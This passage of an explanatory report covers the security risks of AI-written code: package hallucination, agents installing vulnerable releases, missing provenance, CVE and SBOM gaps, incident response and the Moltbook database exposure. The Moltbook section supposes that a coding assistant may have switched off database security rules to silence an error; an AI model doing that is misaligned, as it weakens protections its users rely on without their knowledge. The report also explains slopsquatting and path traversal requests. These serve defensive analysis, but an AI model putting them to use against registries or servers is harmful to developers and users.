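Newer research tries to change the model itself. *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs* (2026) describes further training that shows a model the old and new functions in the same piece of code and teaches it to prefer the new one. The training reduced calls to deprecated functions without harming general coding ability in four models with 1 to 7 billion weights. A simpler method watches the output for a deprecated function, inserts the replacement and has the model continue from there. *What Was Once Learned May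 Need to Be Unlearned* points out that this method adds delay and cost. Both methods need someone to keep a list of retired functions and their replacements.

The models in these studies are small or several generations old, so the results don't show how often today's leading assistants call retired functions.

### Invented packages and slopsquatting

Spracklen and colleagues published the standard measurement of package hallucination at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented package names.

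Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the package names in their answers against the live Python and JavaScript registries in November. Between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages didn't exist. The rate for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the group, was 4.80%, within the range of the closed models. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers contained an invented package.

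It is less clear that commercial models have improved. Churilov first measured rates of 4.62% to 6.10%, close to the old commercial average. The rates fell by about a fifth after he removed false alarms. Most of these were correct import lines where the import name differs from the package name, such as Python's `import cv2` for the package `opencv-python`. Spracklen and colleagues' figure doesn't include the same corrections, so it may be too high for a fair comparison.

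An attacker can exploit these mistakes by asking models many programming questions, noting which of the suggested packages don't exist, and publishing malware under one of those names. If a model later suggests the same name to a developer who tries to install it, the package manager installs the attacker's package without an error. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. Installation alone can be enough to compromise the computer, because some packages run code while they install.

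The attack depends on models repeating the same invented names. In the 2024 data, 81% of the names were each produced by only one model, but Churilov found 104 that all five of his models produced. A single malicious package could therefore reach users of several companies' assistants. Registry rules prevent outsiders from registering some of these names.

Churilov published his list of 104 names by accident on April 30, 2026, and it stayed public for six months. Only one of the names was registered in that time, about the same rate as for names he had never published (24 of 2,178). The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect of publication.

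One of the unpublished names that models invented became a malicious JavaScript package, which the registry later removed. This doesn't show that the attacker got the name from a model or that an assistant led anyone to install the package. The models also suggested at least 23 packages that had contained malware and that the registries had already removed.

The prompt also strongly affects how often models invent packages. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested models that run on a person's own computer. The models invented packages in 0% to 10% of cases for routine requests, but in 40% to 73% for prompts designed to elicit invented packages. Raj and Sahu propose checking whether each package exists before using it. That check stops working once an attacker has registered the name, so they add a classifier that looks for suspicious features in the name and registry record.

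### What changes when an agent can search and install

The models in PinTrace and in Churilov's study answered from memory. A coding agent can search the web, check a package registry, install the packages and run the code. If a package doesn't exist or a function has been removed, the agent gets an error and can try something else. It can also leave out the version and let the package manager pick a recent release. Tools should therefore help most with mistakes that cause errors, and less with vulnerable versions and malicious packages, which install normally.

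Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, had agents set up projects whose files specified vulnerable releases, including `cryptography` 41.0.3. Across nine combinations of model and harness, the agents installed the vulnerable release in all 270 runs. Claude Opus 4.8 often mentioned the CVE, but only after installing the package. A warning at that point still gives the developer time to change a vulnerable version before releasing the program, but it may come too late if a malicious package runs code during installation.

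In another test, the agents' warnings depended partly on what the package manager displayed. Python's `pip` doesn't report vulnerabilities when it installs a package, and neither Claude Opus 4.8 nor GPT-5.5 mentioned any in 20 attempts each. JavaScript's `npm` reports them after installation, and Claude passed on the warning all 20 times, while GPT-5.5 did so only once.

Specific instructions helped more here than in PinTrace. When Bagmar and Saraf told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check every listed version for known CVEs, it stopped before installing a vulnerable release in all 10 runs, up from 2. The general instruction in PinTrace had not helped the same model. Checking one version already in a file may be easier than choosing a safe version from memory, and the agent could stop and ask what to do. But the test covered only one package.

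Bagmar and Saraf's agents didn't invent any packages in a small control test. The project used Celery, a popular tool for running background tasks, but its instructions didn't name the package. All seven models identified it correctly every time, though an obscure package would have been a harder test.

Web search doesn't always solve version problems. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), a benchmark for writing code that fits a particular library version, describes an assistant that failed a task even though it could search for the correct function. The correct function depended on whether the project's version of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, included a certain module. Documentation for the newest version can mislead when a project uses an older one.

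Assistants could also check where software comes from before they install it. Some projects publish a cryptographic signature (which shows who released a file), an SBOM, or build provenance (a signed record of the source and build system that produced the file). In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) added such material to copies of six scientific software projects and asked assistants to install them. In 9 of 1,920 trials (0.5%), the assistant opened some of this material before installing the software or ending the session. No assistant ran a command to verify a signature or build record in these trials or in 194 more with three other models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

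The 0.5% figure may understate how often a typical hosted assistant opens the added material. A small model running on a laptop accounted for 1,200 of the trials and usually finished in two steps without exploring the project. Claude Sonnet 5 accounted for all nine positive trials, opening the material in 2.5% of its 360 trials. A fifth of all the trials used an unmodified copy of the project, which had no added material to open.

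The assistants also had no network access, and the user had asked them to install a copy already on the machine, which may explain why they didn't check its source. The study did not test human developers, many of whom may skip these checks too. But developers who let an agent install software can't assume that the agent will check signatures just because a project publishes them. Shan recommends building the check into the harness, so that it runs before every installation whichever model is in use.

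## Missing origin: effects on vulnerability tracking and software bills of materials

A build record, which assistants rarely check before they install something, covers only part of a program's origin. People use the word provenance for three kinds of knowledge:

- Source provenance is knowledge of which earlier code a piece of code came from, such as a particular version of zlib or an answer on Stack Overflow.
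- Authorship provenance is knowledge of which person, tool or model wrote it.
- Build provenance is a signed record of which source and which build system produced a released file.

A project can have any one of these without the other two. A typical build record contains a hash of the released file (a short code calculated from its contents), the repository's address, the commit ID and the name of the build service, which signs the record. Anyone who downloads the file can recalculate the hash and check the signature to see whether someone has swapped the file since the build. But the record goes back no further than the commit. If the Point Cloud Library had published build records during the nearly nine years when its copy of zlib was unpatched, users could have confirmed that they had exactly the code the maintainers had committed, which included the vulnerability.

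Knowing where code came from doesn't establish who or what wrote it. A developer may copy a folder and note the project and version, but that project may have no record of whether a person or an assistant wrote the code. Conversely, a commit trailer may show that Claude Code wrote a function, but not whether the code is new, reproduced from training data or adapted from a neighboring file.

### Four hard cases

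It is not always simple to say where code came from. The first case below uses the online shop's `order_total` function, which lets a customer order a negative number of items.

| Case | Source | Authorship | Build record |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant reproduces `order_total` from training data with new variable names | Exists, but nobody recorded it | Known if the tool signed the commit | Accurate |
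| An assistant writes five lines of boilerplate that open and read a file | May not exist | Known if the tool signed the commit | Accurate |
| A developer changes 5 of the 40 lines an agent wrote, then commits them all | Same as before the edit | Mixed, and git can't separate the two | Accurate |
| A squash merge combines signed and unsigned commits | Lost if only a commit message mentioned it | Lost if the trailers disappear | Accurate, but covers only the combined commit |

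When a model produces code using logic that another programmer worked out, either could be said to have written it. A developer who wants to know about later fixes needs to identify the original code, while a researcher who compares the safety of assistants needs to know which model produced the new code. There may be no single original, because a model can learn the same logic from many variants.

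A search tool may find a project that contains the same five lines of boilerplate as a developer's code, but this does not show that the code came from that project, because two people can write the same lines independently. The match can still be enough for security purposes. If the matching lines have a flaw, the developer should check their own copy, regardless of who wrote the lines first.

The third case depends on when the developer commits. If they commit the agent's version and then their own changes, `git blame` distinguishes the two. If they edit first and commit once, all 40 lines belong to a commit with the agent's trailer, and a flaw the developer introduced will look like the agent's.

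A squash merge can erase the record of both which code an AI agent wrote and which code was copied from another project. Suppose one commit has an agent's trailer, the next has the message "copied from zlib 1.2.8", and a third adds a handwritten test. The project merges them as a single commit called "Add compression". GitHub may still have the original commits attached to the pull request, which is how Georgia Tech's software recovers them, but a person who downloads the project normally gets only the combined commit. The build record for the next release will correctly identify that combined commit.

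### Doe v. GitHub: removed or never present

A vulnerability scanner gives the same result whether someone removed the record of a piece of code's origin or the code never had one, but the difference can decide a case under US copyright law.

In November 2022, anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI. Copilot's model had been trained on public GitHub code, including theirs, and they alleged that it reproduced their code without the author's name, copyright notice and license. Section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids intentionally removing or altering such "copyright management information", or knowingly distributing copies from which someone has removed it without permission.

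The district court let the claim proceed in 2023 but dismissed it twice in 2024, reasoning that the law covers only identical copies. The complaint contained no example of one, according to the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2024). The programmers argued that GitHub's optional filter for suggestions that match public code proved that Copilot could copy verbatim. The judge answered that the filter doesn't make Copilot more likely to copy these particular programmers' code. Nor was he persuaded by a study of memorization, which had found that Copilot rarely reproduced memorized code in ordinary use and mostly did so when given long excerpts close to the training data.

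Other district courts had rejected the requirement of an identical copy, so the judge allowed an immediate appeal and paused the rest of the case. Saveri, Butterick and colleagues (2024) argued for the programmers against the requirement in *Petition for Permission to Appeal Order Certified Under 28 U.S.C. § 1292(b)*. One of their arguments, specific to software, was that programmers often put copyright information inside the source code itself, so anyone who removes it necessarily creates a copy that isn't identical.

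The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled on September 16, 2026, that the programmers had the right to sue because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury, but it upheld the dismissal of their DMCA claim against the companies. Writing for the three judges in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Miller (2026) explained that the complaint itself described Copilot as a model that predicts the most likely completion from statistical patterns. On that description, Copilot creates new works that never contained the copyright information, so it doesn't remove or alter anything. The programmers lost on this point even though their complaint included outputs they called "essentially verbatim" copies.

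A close resemblance can still help to show that someone removed copyright information from an existing copy, according to CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), a commentary by a technology trade association that filed a brief on the companies' side. Its subtitle says that the court "saves AI Training", which goes too far. The programmers had also suggested that the companies removed the notices when they prepared the training data. The judges treated this "input" theory as forfeited, meaning that the programmers had not properly raised it, and did not decide whether it was right. The court remarked that the "complaint is not about training. It just isn't", as quoted in Vaughan-Nichols's *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers* (2026).

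Two contract claims remain in the complaint. In the first, the plaintiffs accuse all the defendants of breaching open-source licenses that require attribution, a copyright notice and a copy of the license terms. A judge in the Northern District of California refused OpenAI's request to dismiss that claim. In the second, they accuse GitHub, but not OpenAI, of selling licensed material. Duane O'Brien, who directs the Open Source Initiative, told Vaughan-Nichols two days after the ruling that the license question was still before the district court.

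The court's account of the output broadly fits what is known about the models, whose weights don't record which file a pattern came from. The training files did contain this information, and Yang and colleagues found that models sometimes reproduce license and copyright notices. But a model learns such a notice as one more common pattern, so a notice that an assistant writes above a function may not belong to that function.

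A victory on the license claim would help vulnerability tracking only a little. A copyright notice usually names a person or organization and a year. That might lead a developer to the right project, but they would still have to work out which version the code came from and whether an edited copy has the same flaw.

### The tracking argument

Security teams have a different reason to worry about missing origins, which comes down to three steps:

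1. People track known vulnerabilities by the name and version of a component.
2. Code that an assistant writes directly into a project has no component name or version.
3. So when the maintainers of the original code fix a vulnerability, the fix never reaches the copy.

Vulnerability alerts depend on knowing where code came from, because every CVE record has to identify at least one affected product, and composition tools compare those products with a manifest or an SBOM. Static analysis and attacks on the running program can find flaws in code of unknown origin, but they provide less information than an advisory. An advisory confirms that a flaw is real and identifies the version that fixes it, while an analyzer reports a suspicious line that somebody has to assess and repair. The zlib vulnerability that the Point Cloud Library inherited came from faulty pointer arithmetic inside a compression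 routine, and a general rule that catches such a mistake may also flag a lot of harmless code.

The second step applies equally to human copying. Most of the copied files that He and colleagues found had no pointer to their origin, and much of the code they studied is older than coding assistants. Assistants therefore did not create the problem of missing origins, though they could be making it worse.

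The third step assumes that there is an original, but most insecure code from assistants probably has no single original. When a model builds a database query by joining pieces of text, it applies a pattern found in thousands of programs, and no maintainer elsewhere will ever publish a fix for that query. Even a complete record of sources would not fix these flaws.

"Never" is also too strong, since some developers do eventually update their copies. Declaring a dependency doesn't guarantee a prompt update either.

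If an assistant reproduces code and someone later discovers a flaw in that code, the usual vulnerability alert won't reach the project, so the developer has to find the flaw some other way. This may never happen with a small application, but it probably will at a large company with years of generated code, though nobody can say how often.

For newly written flaws, knowing which model wrote the code may be more useful than knowing the code's source. If researchers discover that a certain model tends to omit the same check from login pages, a company that recorded which model wrote which code could search that model's code first. The model's name would then help locate vulnerable code, as a component's name does now. It would be a much weaker clue, because a model makes a given mistake only some of the time, while every copy of a vulnerable package version contains the same faulty code.

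### One snippet without a name

The file-server snippet from 2010 allows a test of this argument on real code. Reduced to its essentials, it does the following:

```js
const uri = url.parse(request.url).pathname;
const file = path.join(process.cwd(), uri);
response.end(fs.readFileSync(file));
```

Suppose the program runs in `/home/myapp` and a visitor asks for `/../../etc/passwd`. The function `path.join` combines the two paths and moves up one folder for each `..`. The result is `/etc/passwd`, a system file that lists the computer's user accounts, and the last line sends it to the visitor. A safe version would check that the resulting path is inside the public folder before reading anything.

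Akhoundali and colleagues describe a second attack on the same code. Many versions load the whole file into memory before sending it, so a visitor can make the server run out of memory and crash by requesting a special system file that never ends.

The team had no package name to search for, so it looked for words that people tend to leave alone when they copy. Developers often rename their own variables, but they can't rename `http.createServer`, which belongs to the JavaScript platform Node.js. GitHub's code search returns at most 1,000 results per query, so the software kept adding words from the files it had already found, which split one large search into many narrower ones. It then took each candidate through these steps:

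1. Semgrep checked whether a visitor's path could reach the function that reads files.
2. The software started the program in an isolated container. In the container's top folder, outside the folder that the program was supposed to share, it had placed a text file with random contents.
3. It requested that file in several disguised forms. If the reply contained the random text, the program was vulnerable beyond doubt.
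4. GPT-4 wrote a patch for the project, because names and layout differed too much from copy to copy for one patch to fit all.
5. The software estimated how severe the flaw was in that project, and the team reported it to the maintainers.

The researchers could thus prove that 1,756 projects were vulnerable without knowing where any of them had obtained the code. This is good evidence that defenders can find vulnerable code even when its origin is unknown. But a research team had to build the search, and the result covers only one pattern in one language. If the flaw had been in a package, a single advisory would have been enough, and every software composition analysis tool would have picked it up.

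Few projects in the study were repaired after detection. The 63 repaired projects are under 4% of those the team broke into. More maintainers were working on repairs when the paper appeared, so the final figure may be higher, but each had to receive a report, believe it and change their own code.

A recorded source would have helped only partly. If every copy had included the address of the page it came from, the team could have searched for that address, and a careful maintainer could have followed it and read the commenters' warnings. But the snippet was never fixed upstream, so there was no fixed release to install. It also had no maintainer who published advisories, so the third step of the argument fits it poorly.

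Chatbots make the snippet even harder to trace. Public code contains so many near-identical copies that nobody can say which one a model learned from, and a developer who gets the code from a chatbot sees no URL or comments.

### How the CVE system counts copies

A vulnerability found in many projects might receive one CVE or hundreds. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), the organizations that assign the numbers, follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on August 25. Several of the rules are relevant to copied and generated code.

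| Situation | Number of CVEs | Strength of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Products are vulnerable because they share the same code | One for all of them | Mandatory |
| Products have the same kind of flaw but don't share code | One each | Recommended |
| The authority can't tell whether they share code | One each | Recommended |
| Products misuse a function that has a safe way to use it | One for each known case | Mandatory |
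| The product was never publicly available | None | Recommended |

Under the first rule, the copy of zlib in the Point Cloud Library shares zlib's number, CVE-2016-9840, and doesn't need its own. But a CVE record doesn't have to name more than one affected product, so the record won't list the Point Cloud Library unless someone knows about the copy and adds it. Without that entry, a user who searches the record for the library finds nothing.

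Some authorities track vulnerabilities in copied code. For example, the EEF CNA, which handles vulnerabilities in software for the programming language Erlang, covers packages that contain code copied from outside projects, such as a C library. It adds its own information to the original project's CVE record instead of assigning a second CVE. This shows that the system can cover copied code well if someone knows where the code was copied from.

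The path traversal snippet is harder to classify. The affected projects share a few lines, which suggests one CVE for all of them. But they also misuse `path.join`, a function that programmers can use safely, which suggests one CVE per project. Two prominent projects received their own CVEs before the current version of the rules took effect. The rules leave such decisions to the authority's judgment, and either answer seems defensible.

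Code from an assistant often falls under the third row of the table. Suppose a model leaves the same check out of 1,000 public programs, with slightly different code each time. An authority that sees two of these programs can't easily tell whether they share code or just look similar, and when in doubt it should assign separate numbers. The 1,000 flaws could therefore add one CVE to the database or 1,000, depending on how much anyone knows about where they came from. This means CVE counts can misrepresent the harm from AI-written code.

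Separate numbers also hide the connection between the programs. A security team that receives an alert about one program has no reason to look at the other 999 unless the description mentions the pattern or the model. A shared number would link them, but an authority could assign one only if it knew about the connection.

Origin also affects who is told about a flaw. When a software company that is a CNA learns of a flaw in a component from another supplier that is also a CNA, the rules require it to notify that supplier and let it assign the CVE number first. A company that finds a flaw in an AI-generated function doesn't know whether such a supplier exists. It will fix its own product, but the original code, if there is any, may stay vulnerable because its supplier was not told.

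The last row of the table matters because much AI-written code never leaves the company that ordered it. A flaw in an internal payroll tool, for example, should not receive a CVE. The company can't rely on a public database for warnings about such code and has to test it itself, whether a person or a model wrote it.

### What an SBOM can record below the package

The two main SBOM formats can describe more than packages. SPDX, which the Linux Foundation maintains, began as a way to document licenses. Because lawyers sometimes need to know about a few copied lines, SPDX can describe a package, a single file or a "snippet", which is a range of lines or bytes within a file. It can also record relationships between these, such as that one file is a copy of another.

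CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP, has a field called "pedigree" for components that somebody derived from other components. It can contain the ancestors of a piece of code, the commits that changed it and the patches applied since. A project that had copied and modified zlib 1.2.8 could record it like this:

```json
{
  "type": "library",
  "name": "our-compression-code",
  "pedigree": {
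    "ancestors": [
      {
        "type": "library",
        "name": "zlib",
        "version": "1.2.8",
        "purl": "pkg:generic/zlib@1.2.8"
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The last line of the ancestor's entry is a package URL, a standard identifier that a scanner can look up in vulnerability records. A scanner that reads the pedigree could warn the project about CVE-2016-9840. A scanner that checks only the component's own name would look for vulnerabilities in `our-compression-code` and find none. If the project had already copied the fix by hand, the warning would be false, and the scanner could avoid it only if the pedigree also listed the patch.

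In practice these fields are usually empty. The common SBOM generators read manifests, lock files (which list the exact version of each package to install) and the packages installed on a machine. These sources work well for declared dependencies, but they don't record that someone pasted code from a forum or that a model reproduced a function from its training data. Some generators also add a hash for each file. The hash can identify an unmodified copy, but any edit, even renaming a variable, changes it completely.

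A person who knows where code came from can fill in the missing fields of a software bill of materials (SBOM), and a tool that compares the code with a large index of public projects can suggest a source. Often nobody knows the source of a function that an assistant wrote, and the SBOM should record that it is unknown. An empty field might mean that the code has no outside source or that nobody checked. SPDX has separate values for "none" and "no assertion" in several of its fields, and CycloneDX lets the producer mark a list of components as complete, incomplete or unknown. If a company ships large amounts of generated code and marks its SBOM as complete, its list of packages may well be complete, but it is claiming more than it can know about copied code.

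Producers can meet US and EU requirements for SBOMs without recording any code snippets, so these requirements give them little reason to do so. The minimum elements that the US government published in 2021 include each component's supplier, name, version and dependencies. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to draw up an SBOM that covers at least the top-level dependencies.

It may be sensible for a software bill of materials not to list every possible code match. A product can contain millions of lines, and such a list would include a great deal of boilerplate with no security value. Recording vendored libraries would bring more benefit for less work, since these are large, have known vulnerabilities and often still contain a version number in their files.

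### An SBOM for AI is about something else

In 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners from the G7 countries issued guidance on SBOMs for AI systems. Such an SBOM lists the AI models that a product contains or depends on, so that customers can find out if one of them has a problem. The guidance does not address the problem of AI-written code, though the name suggests that it does.

A hospital might buy a scheduling program that people wrote entirely by hand but that uses a language model to answer patients' questions. Its SBOM should list that model. The hospital might also buy a billing program that only does arithmetic and contains no model, although a coding agent wrote all of its code. An SBOM for AI systems has no model to list for the billing program, because the coding agent, like a text editor, helped to make the program but isn't part of it.

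Build provenance doesn't fill this gap either, because the build record begins at a commit and the agent has usually finished its work by then. Finding out whether an AI wrote the billing program requires authorship records, such as commit trailers, which may be incomplete and which the hospital normally won't receive. A supplier could add a note to the SBOM by hand, since both formats have room for comments. A note that said only "written with an AI assistant" would apply to a large share of new software and would not help the hospital find vulnerabilities. Naming the model, the date and the files would be more useful, because the hospital could then act on a later warning about flaws common in that model's code.

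## Incident response when the origin of code is unknown

When a company learns of a flaw in its software, it has to confirm the flaw, find every affected place, work out when and how the flaw entered the code, fix it, and notify customers or authorities. The company can do all of this without knowing where the code came from, but some steps take much longer.

| Step | Source provenance | Authorship provenance | SBOM | Without these records |
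|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm | May lead to an advisory or an earlier warning | Little help | Shows whether a named package is present | Attack a test copy |
| Find | Gives a project or text to search for | Lists other code by the same tool | Lists the products that contain a package | Clone search, static analysis, testing |
| Date and explain | Shows which version someone copied | Shows the tool, and perhaps the model | Old SBOMs show when a package arrived | Git history and old releases |
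| Fix | May lead to a finished fix | Little help | Shows which version to replace | Edit and test each place |
| Notify | Identifies the original's maintainer | Little help | Shows which products to warn about | The company's own product and customer lists |

Suppose a company runs 300 small services, and a coding agent has written a function that returns a stored file in 40 of them. All 40 functions have the path traversal flaw. The company knows only that a customer has reported a problem with the invoice service, which contains this code:

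```python
def get_file(name):
    return open(FOLDER + "/" + name, "rb").read()
```

Here `FOLDER` is `/srv/invoices`, so a request for `../../etc/passwd` returns the computer's list of user accounts.

### Confirming the flaw

The team can run a copy of the service on an isolated machine and request a file planted outside the invoice folder, as Akhoundali and colleagues did with the file-server snippet. This test works even if no one knows who wrote the code.

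An SBOM doesn't help here, because the function isn't a package. Even for a vulnerable package, it provides only part of the information responders need. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a meeting of 12 people from six US government agencies, who described SBOMs as raw data that becomes useful only when combined with other sources. To judge whether a vulnerability was present and reachable, the participants also used public databases, paid services and their own intelligence.

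### Finding the other services

If the flaw were in a package, the team could search 300 SBOMs for its name in minutes. Instead, it has to search the code or the project history. Suppose that 9 of the 40 functions are identical, 17 have different names or small edits, and 14 have a different structure, like this one:

```python
def send_document(request):
    target = Path(FOLDER) / request.args["doc"]
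    return target.read_bytes()
```

Suppose also that 24 of the 40 still have the agent's trailer in their commit history. The other 16 lost it in squash merges or never had one.

| Search | Finds | Misses | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text | 9 | 31 | Functions with any changed name or line |
| Clone detection | 26 | 14 | Functions with a different structure |
| Authorship record | 24 | 16 | Functions with no surviving trailer |
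| Clone detection and authorship record | 34 | 6 | Differently structured functions with no trailer |

The clone detector in this example catches every lightly edited copy, but it also returns false alarms. One is a nearly identical function that is safe because it first calls `os.path.basename(name)`, which removes any folder names from the request. Someone has to read each match to tell the vulnerable copies from the safe ones.

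If the team searches by authorship record, it has far more code to read. For example, if the agent had signed 6,000 commits and 210 of them added code that opens a file, the team would have to check all 210 to find the 24 with the flaw. This search also can't find a function with the same flaw that a person wrote by hand, though the text and clone searches might.

The team doesn't know that the total is 40, but it can estimate it from the overlap between two searches, as ecologists do when they count fish by catching, marking and catching again. Both clone detection and the authorship record find 16 of the same functions, so the estimate is

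$$\frac{26 \times 24}{16} = 39$$

Clone detection found 16 of the 24 functions in the authorship record, or two-thirds. If it also finds two-thirds of the functions missing from the record, its 26 matches imply a total of 39. The team has found 34, so about five are probably still missing. The estimate will be too low if the functions that developers rewrote most are also the ones that lost their trailers, because both searches would miss the same code.

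To find the rest, the team has to look for the flaw itself. It can write a static analysis rule that traces user input to any call that opens a file, or attack a test copy of each service. The attack requires the right URL, a login for some services, and several forms of the request. For example, requesting `/etc/passwd` from `send_document` returns the account list, because Python's `Path` discards the first folder when the path joined to it starts with a slash. The same request fails against `get_file`.

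### Dating the flaw and explaining it

The date a flaw entered determines which releases are affected and how far back the team must search its access logs for attacks. `git blame` usually leads to the commit, and a build record connects that commit to a released file. If the oldest flawed function dates from March and the company keeps logs for 90 days, a team investigating in December can't rule out an attack in April.

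When an agent has written the same flawed function in several services, it can be hard to establish why. The agent may have written the first function from its training and copied it into later services, or it may have made the same mistake independently each time. Git records the order of the commits but not which files the agent read before writing them. A saved transcript of the agent's session would show that. Without one, a team that knows which model was involved could ask it for the same function several times in an empty repository. If the flaw keeps appearing, the agent could have produced it in each service without copying.

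The origin of the flawed code affects what the team does next. If a shared template contains the flaw, agents may keep copying it into new services until someone fixes the template.

### Fixing 40 functions

A vulnerable package would need a new version number in each manifest, but the 40 functions need individual edits, or the team can replace them with one shared function that checks the path. Sharing the function takes more work now, but the next fix will need only one edit, and the company can list the function as a named component in its SBOMs. After each change, the team should repeat the attack and check that ordinary downloads still work.

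Services that outsiders can reach, or that hold sensitive files, should come first. *Product Risks Today* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, accepts such prioritizing but expects manufacturers to record each decision with its reasons, a responsible person and a review date. These records may soon matter in court. Under a revised EU liability law, a manufacturer that fails to supply a security update can be responsible for a defect that persists as a result. The law covers products placed on the market from December 9, 2026.

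### Notification under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers software and connected devices that companies supply commercially in the EU. It also covers a remote service that the manufacturer developed or commissioned if a product couldn't perform one of its functions without that service. For example, if customers download invoices through the company's mobile app, the Act probably covers the invoice service, but it doesn't cover a service that only the company's own staff use.

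Most of the act, including the SBOM requirement, applies from December 11, 2027. A manufacturer could meet that requirement without listing any of the 40 functions. Manufacturers don't have to give the SBOM to customers, though authorities can ask for it. The act also requires manufacturers to regularly test the security of all the code in a product and promptly fix vulnerabilities in it.

A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must report it to the component's maintainer and share any fix it has developed. It can't do either for code of unknown origin.

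The reporting duties began on September 11, 2026. They apply when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited a vulnerability, and when there is a severe incident, such as one that compromises a product's ability to protect important data.

| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
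| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | Within one month after the fuller notification |

For an exploited vulnerability, the early warning names the EU countries where the manufacturer knows the product is available. The fuller notification describes the product, the general nature of the flaw and the attack, and what the manufacturer and users can do about it. The final report adds the flaw's severity and impact, details of the fix, and anything known about the attacker. For a severe incident, the final report must include the likely root cause or type of threat. The manufacturer doesn't have to state where the code came from or whether an AI wrote it.

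Manufacturers submit these reports through a single platform to a national response team and ENISA. They must also inform affected users, and an incomplete search could leave some of them without a warning.

If the team finds evidence in its access logs at 10:00 on Monday that an outsider took customer files, the early warning is due by 10:00 on Tuesday and the fuller notification by 10:00 on Thursday. The search for similar functions may take longer, but the early warning doesn't require a complete list. The act's definitions don't settle whether 40 similar functions are one vulnerability or 40, and the authorities that assign CVEs also struggle with this question.

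It isn't always clear when the 24 hours begin. According to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), from cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the act, the European Commission considers a manufacturer aware once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. The reporting platform opened without a field for when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, so companies need to keep their own record. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that manufacturers can learn of a vulnerability from a customer complaint or a news report. They don't have to search all their old products for exploited flaws, but they must report any they learn of, even in products they no longer support.

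### Official guidance on AI-written code

The Cyber Resilience Act has no separate requirements for AI-written code. In *Does the CRA apply to AI-generated code?*, Sonar, which sells code analysis tools, takes this to mean that a manufacturer is as responsible for code written by an assistant or an autonomous agent as for code written by a person. That reading fits the text of the act, which regulates the product and its maker.

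Little recent EU policy on AI and security deals with incidents involving code of unknown origin. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concentrates on AI-powered attacks, access to advanced models and faster patching. It calls for secure coding practices in general and, according to Freshfields, creates no new legal duties.

Some official bodies have addressed coding assistants directly. eu-LISA's technology review has a chapter on their security implications, but it surveys the field and doesn't set rules for manufacturers. In 2026, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged the security industry to develop safeguards for vibe coding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Security Leaders Can Safeguard Against Vibe Coding Security Risks*.

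### The Moltbook exposure

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became popular in January 2026. Its founder said publicly that AI had written all of the site's code. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how the company's researchers gained full access to the site's database within minutes by examining the code that every visitor's browser downloads.

That code contained a key to Supabase, the service that hosted the database. Such a key is safe to publish if the database has row-level security, rules that set which records each user may read or change. Moltbook lacked those rules, so anyone with the key could read and edit the data. The exposed records included 1.5 million access tokens for agents' accounts, 35,000 email addresses, and private messages, some of which contained keys to other companies' services.

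The repair shows how hard it can be to find every affected place, even in a single database. Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on January 31. The first fix, 83 minutes later, protected three tables (sets of records), and a second protected four more. Wiz then found that outsiders could still edit every post. After a third fix, Wiz found more exposed tables, including one with 29,000 email addresses. The last fix came at 01:00, almost three hours after the report.

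Wiz found the flaw by testing the site from outside, without needing to know who had written the code, but this testing could not show how the flaw arose. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that the site was vibe-coded "with zero human touch", but Wiz's report contains no prompts, commits or agent transcripts, and its only evidence of AI authorship is the founder's statement. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported more cautiously that Wiz thought these development practices may have contributed to the flaw.

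The founder had little reason to invent the statement, so AI probably wrote the code. But the flaw was a missing database setting, which could have several explanations. The assistant may never have set up the rules, or it may have switched them off to make an error go away. The founder may also have created the tables by hand in Supabase's control panel. Georgia Tech's researchers at least had OpenClaw's commits to examine. For Moltbook, the database's change history and the assistant's saved sessions might show which explanation is right, if they still exist.

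## Filters and search tools that match output to existing code

A developer who investigates a flaw months after an assistant wrote the code may be unable to find out where the code came from. Some tools therefore compare an assistant's output with existing code as soon as the assistant produces it. Some block or label matches, and others search for a likely source.

### How a matching filter works

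A typical filter goes through four steps:

1. It normalizes the code by removing differences that don't matter, such as spaces and often comments.
2. It cuts the result into short overlapping pieces. With five-character pieces, `total=0` becomes `total`, `otal=` and `tal=0`.
3. It calculates a hash of each piece and looks it up in an index that its developers built the same way from existing code.
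4. If enough pieces match, it blocks the code or adds a reference to the match.

An index of every piece of code would be enormous, so many tools store only some pieces. Winnowing, a method from plagiarism detection, keeps the smallest hash in each group of neighboring hashes. With five-character pieces and groups of four hashes, any two files that share at least eight characters in a row also share a stored hash.

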